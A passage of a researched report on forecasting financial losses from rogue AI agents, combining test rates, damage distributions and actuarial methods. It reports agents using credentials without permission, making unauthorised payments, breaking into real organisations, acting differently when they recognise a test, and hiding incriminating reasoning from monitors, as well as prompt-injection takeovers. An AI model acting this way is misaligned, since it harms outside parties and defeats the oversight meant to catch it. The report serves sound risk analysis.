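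Astra's 0.063% is a rate per task, so it can't be compared directly with the standing example's 0.1%, which is a rate per year. At 1,500 tasks a year, the average implied by IDC's figures for 2025, an agent would have a 61% chance of at least one severity-3 flag in a year. Most of those flags would probably not cost anyone $10,000. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications and used a service's secret credential to read messages without asking permission. OpenAI warns that outside customers use the model differently from its own staff, so the result is a weak guide to the rate among customers.

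Another set of tests measures something closer to honest error. OpenAI gave its models jobs in realistic email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items to make mistakes likely. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases. This fell to 8.0% when Sol was given a policy on when to ask the user first, which is on by default for users. Astra's rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. OpenAI classes all of these outcomes as misaligned, though an unauthorised payment looks the same whether the agent misread the request or knowingly exceeded it.

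To test for takeovers, OpenAI used an automated attacker that plants instructions in material the agent reads. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with Astra. Gray Swan, an outside security firm, used 1,810 attacks and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, 8.5% over 15 attempts would imply a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt. Converting per-attack rates into a yearly rogue rate requires knowing how many attacks an agent meets. At a success rate of 0.21%, an agent that meets one attack a year has a 0.21% yearly risk. If only one agent in a hundred meets an attack each year, the average risk is 0.0021%.

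| Test | What counts as rogue | Rate | Tasks | Safeguards | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | break-in at a real organisation | 0.002% of runs | hacking | classifiers and monitoring off | real, by mistake |
| OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra | flag at severity 3 or above | 0.063% of tasks | staff's coding | standard Codex set-up | simulated |
| OpenAI's office tests, Astra | unintended outcome | 3.0% of cases | office work designed to go wrong | ask-first policy on | test environment |
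| AISI's live runs, seven models | unsanctioned action online | 8.2% of runs | hacking | classifiers off | real, internet open on purpose |
| AISI's simulation, Astra | completed supply-chain attack | 29.2% of runs | hacking | classifiers off | simulated |

The highest of these rates is about 14,000 times the lowest. For a million sessions at $10,000 per incident, the lowest rate gives an expected loss of about $213,000 and the highest gives $2.9 billion. The rates differ so much because they measure different things, so an average of the five would not be a useful estimate of any of them. Anthropic's review estimates how often a hacking exercise ends in a real break-in when the model was never supposed to have internet access. AISI's simulation estimates how often a model attacks outsiders when the exercise is hard, earlier attempts have failed and the internet appears to be open. The replayed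 coding tasks come closest to what an employer would want to know, but they cover only one company's engineers.

### From a test rate to a deployment rate

Forecasters of losses from deployed agents have to start from a test rate and adjust it. A test with the classifiers off overstates the rate for a product that has them on. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. How much lower the rate is with safeguards depends on the share of attempts they stop.

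Task mix usually makes test rates too high as well, because testers choose tasks that are likely to cause trouble. The rate for a whole population is the average of the rates for each type of task, weighted by that type's share of the work. If one session in 1,000 is difficult security work with a 10% rogue rate, and the other 999 have a rate of 0.01%, the overall rate is 0.02%. Applying the security rate to every session would give an estimate 500 times too high, and applying the everyday rate would give one half the correct size. A sample of ordinary tasks can therefore understate the rate if it misses a small amount of dangerous work.

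A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work, so the test can understate how often it misbehaves. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Leaving out the tasks where either model showed such awareness did not remove Astra's advantage over Sol. Apollo found awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

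A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test, which makes the test rate too high. It might attack simulated targets because nobody can get hurt. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September result, according to Help Net Security. But a possible overestimate is only limited reassurance, because a deployed agent could wrongly conclude that it is in a simulation and do real damage. Mythos 5 made that mistake when it reasoned that publishing its package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

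Undetected and unreported incidents bias every observed rate downward. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by its July disclosure had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first review also missed test sessions because, Mynavi News reports, the company hurried to publish and relied on an AI-driven search, trusting Claude's account of what it had found. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI disclosed this only after Reuters had made it public. If reviewers find one incident in four, the true rate is four times the observed one, though false alarms inflate the observed rate.

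Detection rates can also differ between models, which distorts comparisons. The monitor in OpenAI's replay judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop from 73 flags for Sol to 34 for Astra could therefore be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe misbehaviour but only 50% of Astra's (invented figures), the true counts would be about 91 and 68, and Astra's count would be 25% lower than Sol's instead of 53% lower.

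A new model version can move the rate in either direction, even on similar tests. OpenAI placed a forbidden target next to some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra, the newer model, did so in none. But in AISI's simulation, also a hacking test with classifiers off, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack. A company that had seen only the first result would have wrongly expected the upgrade to make its agents safer in both tests. In Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest of the three models stopped by itself. This suggests some improvement, but Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

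Greater skill can raise the rate of successful attacks even if a model attempts them no more often. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models were following instructions, so the test measured ability, and the network had no security staff to respond. If most of an older agent's rogue attempts failed, a rate based on successful attacks would understate the risk from a more capable successor that made attempts just as often.

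Attackers add a bias to the estimate that grows with time. Gray Swan's attacks came from contests in the first half of 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had designed them around Astra's weaknesses. Real attackers can study a model once it is on sale, and they will repeat whatever works. In the invented breakdown at the start of this section, each agent meets two attacks a year, and each attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If attackers became ten times as active and ten times as successful, takeovers would rise from 200 a year to nearly 20,000, and the expected loss would rise from $10 million to a little over $200 million, with no change in how often agents make mistakes or overstep on their own.

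## Estimating the damage from one incident

The running example assumes that each rogue agent causes $10,000 of damage, but that figure is invented. There are hardly any insurance claims for damage by agents from which to estimate a real one. Forecasters therefore either work out what damage a particular agent could do or use figures from other kinds of computer incidents.

### Reach, magnitude and recovery

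The damage terms in Nagaraj and Lee's adaptation of the credit formula combine as follows:

- damage = blast radius × severity
- severity = magnitude × (1 − recoverability)
- recoverability = chance of timely detection × chance of repair after detection

Suppose a rogue refund agent can reach 500 customer accounts and overpays each by $50. The chances of timely detection (80%) and repair (75%) are the same as in the earlier payments example.

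- Recoverability is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%.
- Severity is $50 × (1 − 0.60) = $20 per account.
- Damage is 500 accounts × $20 = $10,000.

This $10,000 is an average over incidents. If a repair either works completely or fails completely, 60% of incidents cost nothing and 40% cost the full $25,000.

Because the chances of detection and repair are multiplied, good detection can't make up for poor repair. Perfect detection would lower the average damage to $6,250, and a detection rate of 40% would raise it to $17,500. If the agent had leaked the customers' data instead, the chance of repair would be zero, and so would recoverability. Early detection could then help only by reducing the blast radius, stopping the agent before it reached more accounts.

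Nagaraj and Lee treat detection as either timely or too late. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Damage Distributions*, a web page of starting values for such estimates, increases the damage with the delay. It leaves the damage unchanged if someone catches the failure within a day, and multiplies it by 1.5 for a delay of up to a week, by 3 for up to a month and by 5 beyond that. These multipliers are assumptions, but a gradual penalty seems more realistic for failures such as slow corruption of records, where every day adds to the repair work.

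Blast radius is the hardest part to estimate, because agents often hold permissions they never use. Banks have a similar problem with undrawn credit lines, and they count a fraction of the unused credit as exposure, using a "credit conversion factor". Nagaraj and Lee propose a "capability conversion factor" for unused permissions. If the refund agent has an unused permission covering another 9,500 accounts, a factor of 10% adds 950 accounts to the blast radius and raises the damage to $29,000. An attacker who finds the permission may use all of it, which would raise the blast radius to 10,000 accounts and the damage to $200,000.

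An estimate can also overstate the damage by counting everything within the agent's reach as lost. Srivastava warns that nominal exposure is not a loss estimate, and distinguishes between the total a business activity puts at risk, the part the AI system influenced, the decisions a failure affected and the decisions that ended in harm. Suppose a company pays out $20 million in refunds a year, $8 million of it through an agent. If the agent overpays $25,000 and the company recovers $15,000, the damage is $10,000. The $8 million is mainly a guide to how much worse the damage could have been.

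### Subtracting the losses that would have happened anyway

People who process refunds make mistakes too. Srivastava defines incremental loss as the loss with the AI system minus the loss in a stated baseline, such as the same work done by staff. Suppose staff doing the million agents' work would make 20,000 mistakes a year at $200 each, for a loss of $4 million. The agents' expected loss is $10 million, so the incremental loss is $6 million. If the staff would instead have lost $12 million, the incremental loss is −$2 million, so the agents save money even though 1,000 of them go rogue every year.

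The subtraction has to use yearly totals, because the mistakes that staff would have made don't correspond one-to-one with the agents' incidents. In this example, an agent's incident costs 50 times as much as a clerk's mistake, but clerks' mistakes are 20 times as common. Using only one of these ratios would be misleading, since the agents' yearly total is 2.5 times the staff's.

The choice of baseline can change the answer as much as the data do. If nobody would have done the work without agents, the baseline loss is zero and the whole $10 million is incremental. Srivastava adds that the difference shows what the system caused only if the comparison is suitably designed. If a company gives its agents the easy refunds and its staff the disputed ones, the agents will lose less even if the staff are better at the job.

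*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates software teams that mix developers and AI agents in 432 scenarios and compares them with developer-only teams. Bugs that reached users were the largest cost, but teams with highly capable agents were still typically cheaper than developer-only teams. Less capable agents gave no consistent advantage. The totals include wages and the price of running the agents, so they don't isolate the additional loss from bugs. But they show why a large damage figure alone is weak evidence that agents make things worse.

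### Borrowed figures from data breaches

The web estimate described earlier used $4.88 million per incident. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) traces this figure to the average in IBM's 2024 report on the cost of data breaches. Replacing the $10,000 in the standing example with this figure would raise the expected loss from $10 million to $4.88 billion.

The average cost of a company's data breach is a poor estimate of the damage from one agent's mistake. That average includes only events serious enough to count as breaches, whereas many rogue actions are small or reversed within the hour. In the replayed coding tasks, for example, a severity-3 flag could mean the agent had read some messages without permission. Multiplying a rate that counts such events by the average cost of a breach will give far too high a total.

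Breaches also involve a different kind of harm. Xu and colleagues sorted 10,037 publicly reported security incidents by type and found that 93.1% exposed private or secret information, while 26.6% disrupted operations (an incident can do both). In most of the agent failures they cite, an agent deleted a production database or, in one case, a user's entire home directory. A company that restores a deleted database from a backup may have no customers to notify and no lawsuits to settle.

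Some incidents could cost far more than a typical breach, though. To check the scale of their own figures, Xu and colleagues collected 31 public losses from computer failures, attacks and AI errors. Five of them show the range:

| Event | Loss |
|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot misstates a fare policy (2024) | $812 |
| Lawyers file citations that an AI system made up (2023) | $5,000 |
| Capital One's cloud data breach (2019) | $190 million |
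| Knight Capital's trading software sends erroneous orders (2012) | $460 million |
| Cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a payments company (2024) | $2.3 billion (company projection) |

The largest loss is almost three million times the smallest. None of these is an insurance claim for an AI agent's actions. Xu and colleagues don't use them to estimate how often such losses happen, and they set the amount at stake in a single agent task far below the average cost of a breach.

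### Mean and median damage

When losses vary this much, a typical incident costs much less than the average, as Delegation Risk Framework's figures for data damage show. The page separately suggests that 70% of incidents are minor, 25% moderate and 5% major, and the table applies that split to its three kinds of data damage.

| Data damage | Share of incidents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, recoverable | 70% | $500 | $600 |
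| Corruption that requires a restore | 25% | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Breach | 5% | $200,000 | $410,000 |

Across all incidents, the median loss is about $700 and the mean is about $25,000. Breaches are one incident in twenty but account for 83% of the mean.

Calculating an expected loss requires the mean cost per incident, because the total cost of 1,000 incidents is 1,000 times their average. With these figures, the expected loss in the standing example would be $25 million a year. Using the median would give $700,000, which is about 35 times too low. The median is instead an estimate of what an operator should expect to pay the next time something goes wrong.

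The page lists IBM's breach report and insurance claims among its calibration sources, but doesn't show how these figures were derived from them. Each kind of damage follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The mean is therefore the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread. For breaches, σ is 1.2, so the mean is about twice the median. If σ were 2, the mean would be more than seven times the median. Nobody yet has enough insurance claims to tell which spread is right for agents.

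### Pricing agent losses task by task

Xu and colleagues use a method called trace-economic underwriting, which prices one episode at a time to avoid relying on a single average. An episode consists of a customer, a task and a trace, which is the log of everything the agent did. They argue that an insurer can't price an agent by its model alone, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a financial workflow.

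A program first sorts the actions in the trace into classes, such as reading, writing, sending a message or deleting. It then gives each action a score for irreversibility:

- 0 for reading
- 0.10 for editing a file under version control
- 0.80 for sending an email
- 0.90 for a committed financial transaction
- 1.00 for a permanent deletion

The program multiplies this score by a weighted sum of four others, for how far the action's harm could spread, its uncertainty, its timing and how clearly the loss could be traced to the agent from the log. It then combines the results for all the actions in an episode into one score, giving the worst actions extra weight, and converts that score into a probability of loss. The expected claim is this probability times the likely size of the loss for that customer and task, reduced to allow for weak proof and the terms of the policy.

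In one worked case, an agent has to repair the way a program reads dates and then run a migration (a bulk update) on a live database. It takes ten actions, only two of which change anything. The estimated probability of a loss is 4.7% while the agent is reading files, 5.9% after it edits the code, 22.6% after it runs the migration without a trial run, and 22.1% at the end. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324 because it includes an allowance for unusually bad outcomes. An operator who required a review whenever the probability passed 15% at an irreversible step would have stopped the agent at the migration.

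Because the score multiplies everything else by irreversibility, an agent that only reads gets a zero, even if it reads confidential messages it has no right to see. The program still converts that zero into a 4.7% probability of loss, which on the same stake would be an expected loss of about $1,400.

For their simulations, Xu and colleagues assumed the following losses. The medians and the last column follow from their assumptions.

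| Task | Chance of failure | Median loss | Mean loss | Expected loss per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 7% | $3,000 | $4,100 | $290 |
| Web and support | 10% | $8,100 | $13,400 | $1,300 |
| Coding | 12% | $14,800 | $24,300 | $2,900 |
| Financial | 15% | $163,000 | $501,000 | $75,000 |

The loss sizes are more useful than the failure probabilities, which Xu and colleagues set to match failure rates on published benchmarks. Failing a benchmark task usually means not completing it. Few such failures cost anyone money, and no company would keep using an agent that lost $75,000 per financial task.

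The expected loss depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If all 1,000 rogue agents in the standing example worked on documents, the expected loss would be $4.1 million a year. If 50 of them worked in finance instead, it would be about $29 million, and 87% of that would come from those 50.

In 25,000 simulated episodes, a flat price for every customer differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for the trace-based price. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and undercharged financial customers by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would have good reason to leave, and if they left, the price for everyone else would rise.

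The $569 figure makes the method look better than it is, because Xu and colleagues generated the simulated actions from the same hidden failure probability that the method then had to estimate. Real traces are less informative. In 5,000 real coding runs, a failed run had a higher risk score than a successful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could prevent losses, using 1,000 real coding traces. Their rule sent an episode to review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. It selected 18.8% of episodes and lowered the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes by 72%, to about $3,100. More accurate pricing did not reduce these losses, because a premium only moves a loss from the customer to the insurer.

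The actions in these traces are real, but the dollar losses come from rules set by Xu and colleagues. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. Xu and colleagues take this as support for the labels but not for the size of the losses. In the same audit, the reviewer fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. The method seems most useful for ranking tasks by risk, and an insurer would need data from real claims before trusting its prices.

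### Losses with no stable average

Even a large set of claims might not settle the mean. Maillart and Sornette (2018), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 incidents between 2000 and November 2008 in which organisations, mostly in the US, lost control of people's personal data. The largest exposed more than 90 million identities. Above a threshold u of about 70,000 identities, the sizes followed a power law:

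probability that an incident has size V or more = (u / V)^b

The tail exponent b was 0.7, give or take 0.1, and was about the same for businesses, schools, governments and medical organisations. A small exponent means extreme incidents are relatively common. At 0.7, incidents ten times as large are only about five times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds about twice as much to the mean as the one before. Without an upper limit on size, these additions never end and the theoretical mean is infinite, as it is for any exponent of 1 or below.

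Real losses have an upper limit, so their mean is finite, but the mean depends on that limit. Suppose the damage from a rogue agent follows a power law with exponent 0.7, a minimum of $10,000 and a maximum of M dollars.

- The median is the V for which (10,000 / V)^0.7 = 1/2. This gives V = 10,000 × 2^(1/0.7), or about $27,000.
- The mean is very close to (0.7 / 0.3) × 10,000^0.7 × (M^0.3 − 10,000^0.3).

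| Largest possible loss (M) | Median | Mean | Expected loss from 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $27,000 | $160,000 | $160 million |
| $1 billion | $27,000 | $0.7 million | $0.7 billion |
| $100 billion | $27,000 | $2.9 million | $2.9 billion |

Raising the limit from $1 billion to $100 billion leaves the median unchanged and quadruples the mean. With the higher limit, three quarters of the expected loss comes from incidents above $1 billion, although only about one incident in 3,200 is that large. At 1,000 incidents a year, one that large would occur roughly every three years. Two or three years of records could easily contain none, and their average would then be much too low.

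The uncertainty in the exponent also matters. With a $1 billion limit, an exponent of 0.8 gives a mean of about $360,000, and an exponent of 0.6 gives about $1.5 million.

Losses from agents may not have such a heavy tail. Maillart and Sornette counted identities, not dollars, and the cost of a breach may rise more slowly than the number of people affected. If the cost grew with the square root of the number of identities, the exponent for dollars would be 1.4. A power law with that exponent and a minimum loss of $10,000 has a mean of $35,000, even with no upper limit. Maillart and Sornette's data are also old, and they suspect that the data omit many small incidents.

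The natural upper limit on the damage from one incident is the agent's blast radius. Maillart and Sornette found that an organisation with ten times the staff had largest losses about 20 times as big. They also inferred that attackers who had broken in could take many identities with little more effort than a few. If rogue agents behave similarly, restricting their access would reduce the damage from a typical incident only slightly but would reduce the average damage a lot. In the table, the mean damage from an agent that can destroy at most $10 million is less than a quarter of that from an agent that can destroy up to $1 billion.

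### A comparison with the cost of all cybercrime

Since the mean is so uncertain, it helps to compare any large total with losses that already occur. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate has three parts:

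- about $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, scaled up from a US academic survey
- about $200 billion in direct losses and response costs for businesses, scaled up from a UK government survey
- about $100 billion in additional spending on defence

The estimate leaves out lost business, stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations because these are harder to measure. Scaling two countries' surveys up to the whole world is a rough method, and GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* has, by its own account, not had formal peer review. It is still more careful than many other estimates. Lukosiute and colleagues examined 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, and note that security vendors gain publicity from large ones. Möller's *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep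 Learning* (2025), a paper on decoy servers, repeats as background a projection of $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, which is 21 times GovAI's central figure.

The largest total in the web estimate was $379 billion a year, about three quarters of GovAI's figure for all cybercrime. Since a breach average describes losses to businesses, this total implies that 77,655 escaped agents would do almost twice as much damage to businesses as all the world's cybercriminals do now. That is possible, because losses from agents would come on top of existing crime and would include accidents. At Xu and colleagues' $24,300 for a coding failure, the same number of escapes would cost $1.9 billion.

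A loss of $1.9 billion would be about 0.4% of GovAI's central figure, far too small to notice in an estimate whose interval is $900 billion wide. Lukosiute and colleagues doubt that even much larger increases caused by AI would be directly detectable in the totals. They suggest looking for more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malware and discussion of AI tools on criminal forums.

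## When multiplying averages gives the wrong expected loss

There are two ways to get a total expected loss from a count of agents, a rogue rate and a damage figure. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook on insurance mathematics, describes one model that adds up the losses from each contract and another that combines the number of losses with their size. For a million agents, one can add up each agent's expected loss or multiply the number of incidents by the average damage. Adding gives the correct total under very weak conditions, but multiplying does so only with the right kind of average.

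### Adding expected losses

Let A and B be the losses that two agents cause in a year, and let p(a, b) be the probability that A equals a and B equals b. The expected loss from the pair takes two lines:

- E[A + B] is the sum of p(a, b) × (a + b) over all combinations of a and b.
- This splits into the sum of p(a, b) × a plus the sum of p(a, b) × b, which is E[A] + E[B].

The expected total loss is the sum of the agents' expected losses, even if the agents don't fail independently. This property is called the linearity of expectation. Correlation between agents makes bad years worse but doesn't change the average loss. If each of two agents has a 0.1% chance of doing $10,000 of damage, their combined expected loss is $20. If they fail independently, the chance of a $20,000 loss is one in a million. If they always fail together, that chance is 0.1%, and the expected loss is still $20.

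Srivastava sets two conditions for adding expected losses this way. Each expected loss must be finite, which rules out only the power laws with no upper limit described above. The second condition, that no loss is counted twice, is much easier to break.

### Averaging over agents and averaging over incidents

Suppose the million agents fall into two groups, with these invented figures:

| Group | Agents | Rogue rate per year | Rogue agents a year | Damage per incident | Expected loss |
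|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | 900,000 | 0.01% | 90 | $1,000 | $90,000 |
| Broad access | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | $100,000 | $10,000,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.019% | 190 | | $10,090,000 |

By linearity, the true expected loss is the sum, $10.09 million. An analyst might instead estimate the loss each of the company's agents would cause if it went rogue, and average that over all the agents to get 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,900. Multiplying this average by a million agents and the average rogue rate of 0.019% gives about $2.07 million, roughly a fifth of the true figure.

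The $10,900 average is too low because it gives narrow-access agents 90% of the weight, though they cause only 47% of the incidents. Averaged over the 190 incidents, the damage is $10,090,000 / 190, or about $53,100 per incident, and multiplying that by 190 gives the total damage of $10.09 million again. The average should use the same unit as the rogue rate, so if the rate counts incidents, each incident counts once in the average.

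The size of the error has a simple formula:

true expected loss / product of averages = 1 + r × (SD of rate / mean rate) × (SD of damage / mean damage)

Here SD is the standard deviation across agents, and r is the correlation between an agent's rogue rate and the damage it would do. In the example, r is 1 and the two ratios are 1.42 and 2.72, so the true loss is 4.87 times the product. The product is exact when r is zero, or when every agent has the same rate or the same damage. Damage varies so much that even a weak correlation can matter. If the SD of damage were ten times its mean, an r of 0.1 would make the true loss 2.4 times the product.

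The correlation can also be negative. *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* (2019) found a significant negative link between the number and size of a local government's property insurance claims from 2009 to 2011. Agents could show a similar pattern if companies watch the ones with broad access most closely. Swapping the two rogue rates in the table gives a true expected loss of $1.9 million, while the product of averages gives $9.9 million.

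Actuaries can model the link between frequency and severity. *Bayesian CART models for aggregate claim modeling* (2024) lists three ways to do so, one of which lets the predicted severity depend directly on the number of claims. All three need plenty of claims data, which nobody has for agents, so choosing the average carefully is safer for now.

Bank regulators already require an average over incidents. Under the capital rules published by BIS, a bank's estimate of loss given default can't be lower than the long-run average over all observed defaults. For corporate and government loans, exposure at default must also be averaged over defaults, not over time. The distinction matters when bad years bring both more incidents and worse ones. Suppose the million agents have 500 incidents at $4,000 each in a quiet year and 1,500 at $12,000 each in a bad one. Losses are $2 million and $18 million,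 an average of $10 million a year. Averaging the two years' damage figures gives $8,000 per incident, and multiplying that by the average of 1,000 incidents a year gives only $8 million. Averaging over all 2,000 incidents gives $10,000 per incident and the correct $10 million a year.

Even a correct average loss per incident holds only for the mix of agents it was calculated from. If the company in the two-group example doubles its narrow-access agents to 1.8 million, it will have 280 incidents a year and an expected loss of $10.18 million. Using the old average of $53,100 per incident would give $14.9 million. The BIS rules guard against this error by calling for banks to estimate exposure at default on groups of similar loans. They discourage, for example, applying data from credit lines with small unused limits to lines with large ones. The equivalent for agents would be to measure damage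 on agents with few spare permissions and apply the result to agents with many.

The rate and the damage can also cover different periods. *The Calculus of Expected Loss* (2012) points out that banks usually test their default estimates over 12 months, while loss given default is a lifetime value, because recoveries can take years. An agent that leaks customer data in December may cause lawsuits that settle three years later. Multiplying a yearly rogue rate by the costs paid in the same year would leave out those settlements.

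### Wrong-way risk

The rate and the damage can also rise and fall together for a single agent as its circumstances change. Banks call this wrong-way risk. *Counterparty Risk FAQ* (2011) gives the example of a bank that holds an oil contract with an airline. When oil becomes more expensive, the airline owes the bank more and is also more likely to go bankrupt and fail to pay.

The same effect is stronger in the attacks that Nagaraj and Lee warn about, which worsen all three factors at once. An attacker can make the agent act harmfully while also gaining extra privileges and suppressing logs. Because the factors worsen together, the average of their product is larger than the product of their averages.

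Suppose attackers are active for half the year, and the $10 million in the running example came from multiplying the averages of three factors: the chance of a harmful action, the reach, and the share of the harm that nobody recovers.

- If attacks triple one factor and leave the other two alone, $10 million is correct.
- If attacks triple two factors, those factors are 1 and 1 in calm periods and 3 and 3 under attack. Their product averages (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, while the product of their averages is 2 × 2 = 4. The true expected loss is $12.5 million.
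- If attacks triple all three, the average product is (1 + 27) / 2 = 14 and the product of averages is 8. The true expected loss is $17.5 million.

Averaging over incidents also fixes this, but only if one averages the damage as a whole. Three quarters of the incidents in the last case happen during attacks. Averaging reach and the unrecovered share separately over all the incidents and then multiplying gives the wrong figure, $15.6 million, because those two factors still rise together among the incidents. Srivastava's breakdown into failure, harm and severity avoids the problem without assuming independence, because each factor is conditional on the ones before it. However, each factor then needs evidence from the cases it is conditional on, and a test of the safeguards during ordinary errors isn't evidence of how they hold up under attack.

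Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 episodes of a customer-operations agent, each with 12 consequential steps and no added safeguards. An attack changed several settings at once:

| Setting | Ordinary episode | Episode under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes | 97% | 3% |
| Chance of a harmful financial action at each step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Recoverable share of the harm | 85% | 25% |
| Reach, relative to an ordinary episode | 1 | 2.5 |
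| Probability of an irreversible transfer (median $80,000) | 0.5% | 10% |

Over 12 steps, the chance of at least one harmful financial action is about 5% in an ordinary episode and 91% under attack. Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per episode, but the average loss in the simulation was $1,775, or 2.1 times as much.

The gap is far larger for extreme losses. One episode in a thousand lost more than about $373,000 (the 99.9% quantile), which is 210 times the expected loss. Doubling the $838 would give roughly the right average but little idea of how much a bad episode loses. Attacks triggered only 3% of all episodes but 98% of the worst 1%.

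These parameters are illustrative, so the 2.1 can't be used to correct other estimates. The direction of the error doesn't depend on the exact values as long as attacks push all the factors the same way, which is plausible but not guaranteed. *Disentangling wrong-way risk* (2016) notes that dependence can also lower the expected loss, which bankers call right-way risk. For example, an operator might notice an attack and shut its agents down within minutes, so that the attack does less damage than an error that goes unnoticed for a month.

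In credit, the evidence suggests that default rates and loss rates rise together, which is the wrong-way direction. *Two Models of Stochastic Loss Given Default* (2012) cites a correlation of 0.75 between the two yearly rates in the United States. There is no comparable figure for agents. Takeovers probably follow the same pattern, since an attacker gains from both wider access and slower detection. It's less clear whether honest errors do, since nobody is trying to hide them.

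The Basel Committee's *Background note on LGD quantification* (2004) shows how to multiply safely when both factors depend on the state of the economy. Its formula uses the probability of default and the loss given default for the same state, a severe downturn. For agents, this means calculating the expected loss once for ordinary conditions and once for attacks, then weighting each result by how often those conditions occur. The BIS rules also require a larger safety margin in the exposure estimate when a bank can expect defaults and exposure to rise together. A margin is cruder than separate calculations, but it may be the only option for an operator that can't tell which of its past incidents were attacks.

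### Double counting

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an invoice, and the agent that reads it misuses its payment tool and sends $10,000 to the wrong account. A risk register (a company's list of what could go wrong and what it would cost) might have separate rows for prompt injection, tool misuse and fraudulent payment. If all 1,000 incidents in the standing example happened this way and each row included the full $10,000 per incident, the register would show a total expected loss of $30 million instead of $10 million.

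Kovrr's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 Into Expected Loss* (2026) finds this error in the way companies use a popular list of ten agent security risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. Kovrr sells risk-quantification software, so it has an interest in the subject, but the argument is easy to check. Some of the ten categories, such as memory poisoning, describe how an incident begins. Others, such as tool misuse, describe how it leads to damage. Two, cascading failures and rogue agents, are outcomes that the rest can produce. Giving every category its own expected loss therefore counts the same loss more than once.

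Kovrr's remedy is to list events that cost money and treat the categories as paths to them. For an agent that pays supplier invoices, the event is an unauthorised payment, and the paths are a poisoned invoice, a fraudulent instruction from another agent, stolen credentials and a compromised tool. The event's frequency is the sum of the four paths' frequencies. This sum is slightly too high if some incidents need two paths at once, such as a poisoned invoice that works only through a compromised tool.

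Consequences, like causes, can be counted twice. Srivastava's rule is to record each amount once, where it is priced. If the $10,000 already includes a regulator's fine, adding a separate row for fines counts it again. Agents that other agents turned rogue can also be counted twice, since a measured rogue rate may already include them.

Sometimes the amount of overlap between rows is unknown. Srivastava gives bounds for a case in which overlapping rows count only once, at the largest amount. The true expected loss is at least the largest row and at most the sum of all the rows. For three rows of $10 million, this gives a range of $10 million to $30 million, which is wide, but giving only one end would hide the uncertainty.

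### Calculating by group and by cause

The remedy for both problems is to split the calculation until each multiplication is safe, then add up the results:

1. Divide the agents into groups with similar access and similar work.
2. For each group, list the events that cost money and the causes that lead to them, and assign each dollar of loss to one row.
3. For each row, multiply the number of agents by the rogue rate for that cause and by the damage averaged over incidents with that cause.
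4. Add the rows, which linearity allows even if they are correlated.

Kovrr recommends estimating severity once per agent and using that estimate for every path, which would skip part of the third step. It reasons that the agent's permissions limit the damage whatever goes wrong. That is a sound argument about the maximum damage, but expected loss depends on the average. If attackers widen an agent's reach and delay detection, takeovers will cost more on average than errors by the same agent.

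Splitting the standing example by cause, as before, shows how much this can matter. The damage figures below are invented, but they keep the average at $10,000.

| Cause | Rogue agents a year | Damage per incident | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 400 | $2,000 | $0.8 million |
| Misaligned pursuit | 400 | $3,000 | $1.2 million |
| Takeover | 200 | $40,000 | $8 million |
| All | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |

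With a flat $10,000 per incident, tripling the number of attacks raised the expected loss from $10 million to $14 million. With separate damage figures, the 600 takeovers alone cost $24 million and the total is $26 million. A new model that is half as likely to overstep its limits saves $0.6 million, compared with $2 million under the flat figure. The flat figure gives the right total for the present mix of causes, but it is unreliable for predicting losses when the mix changes or for deciding which safeguard is worth buying.

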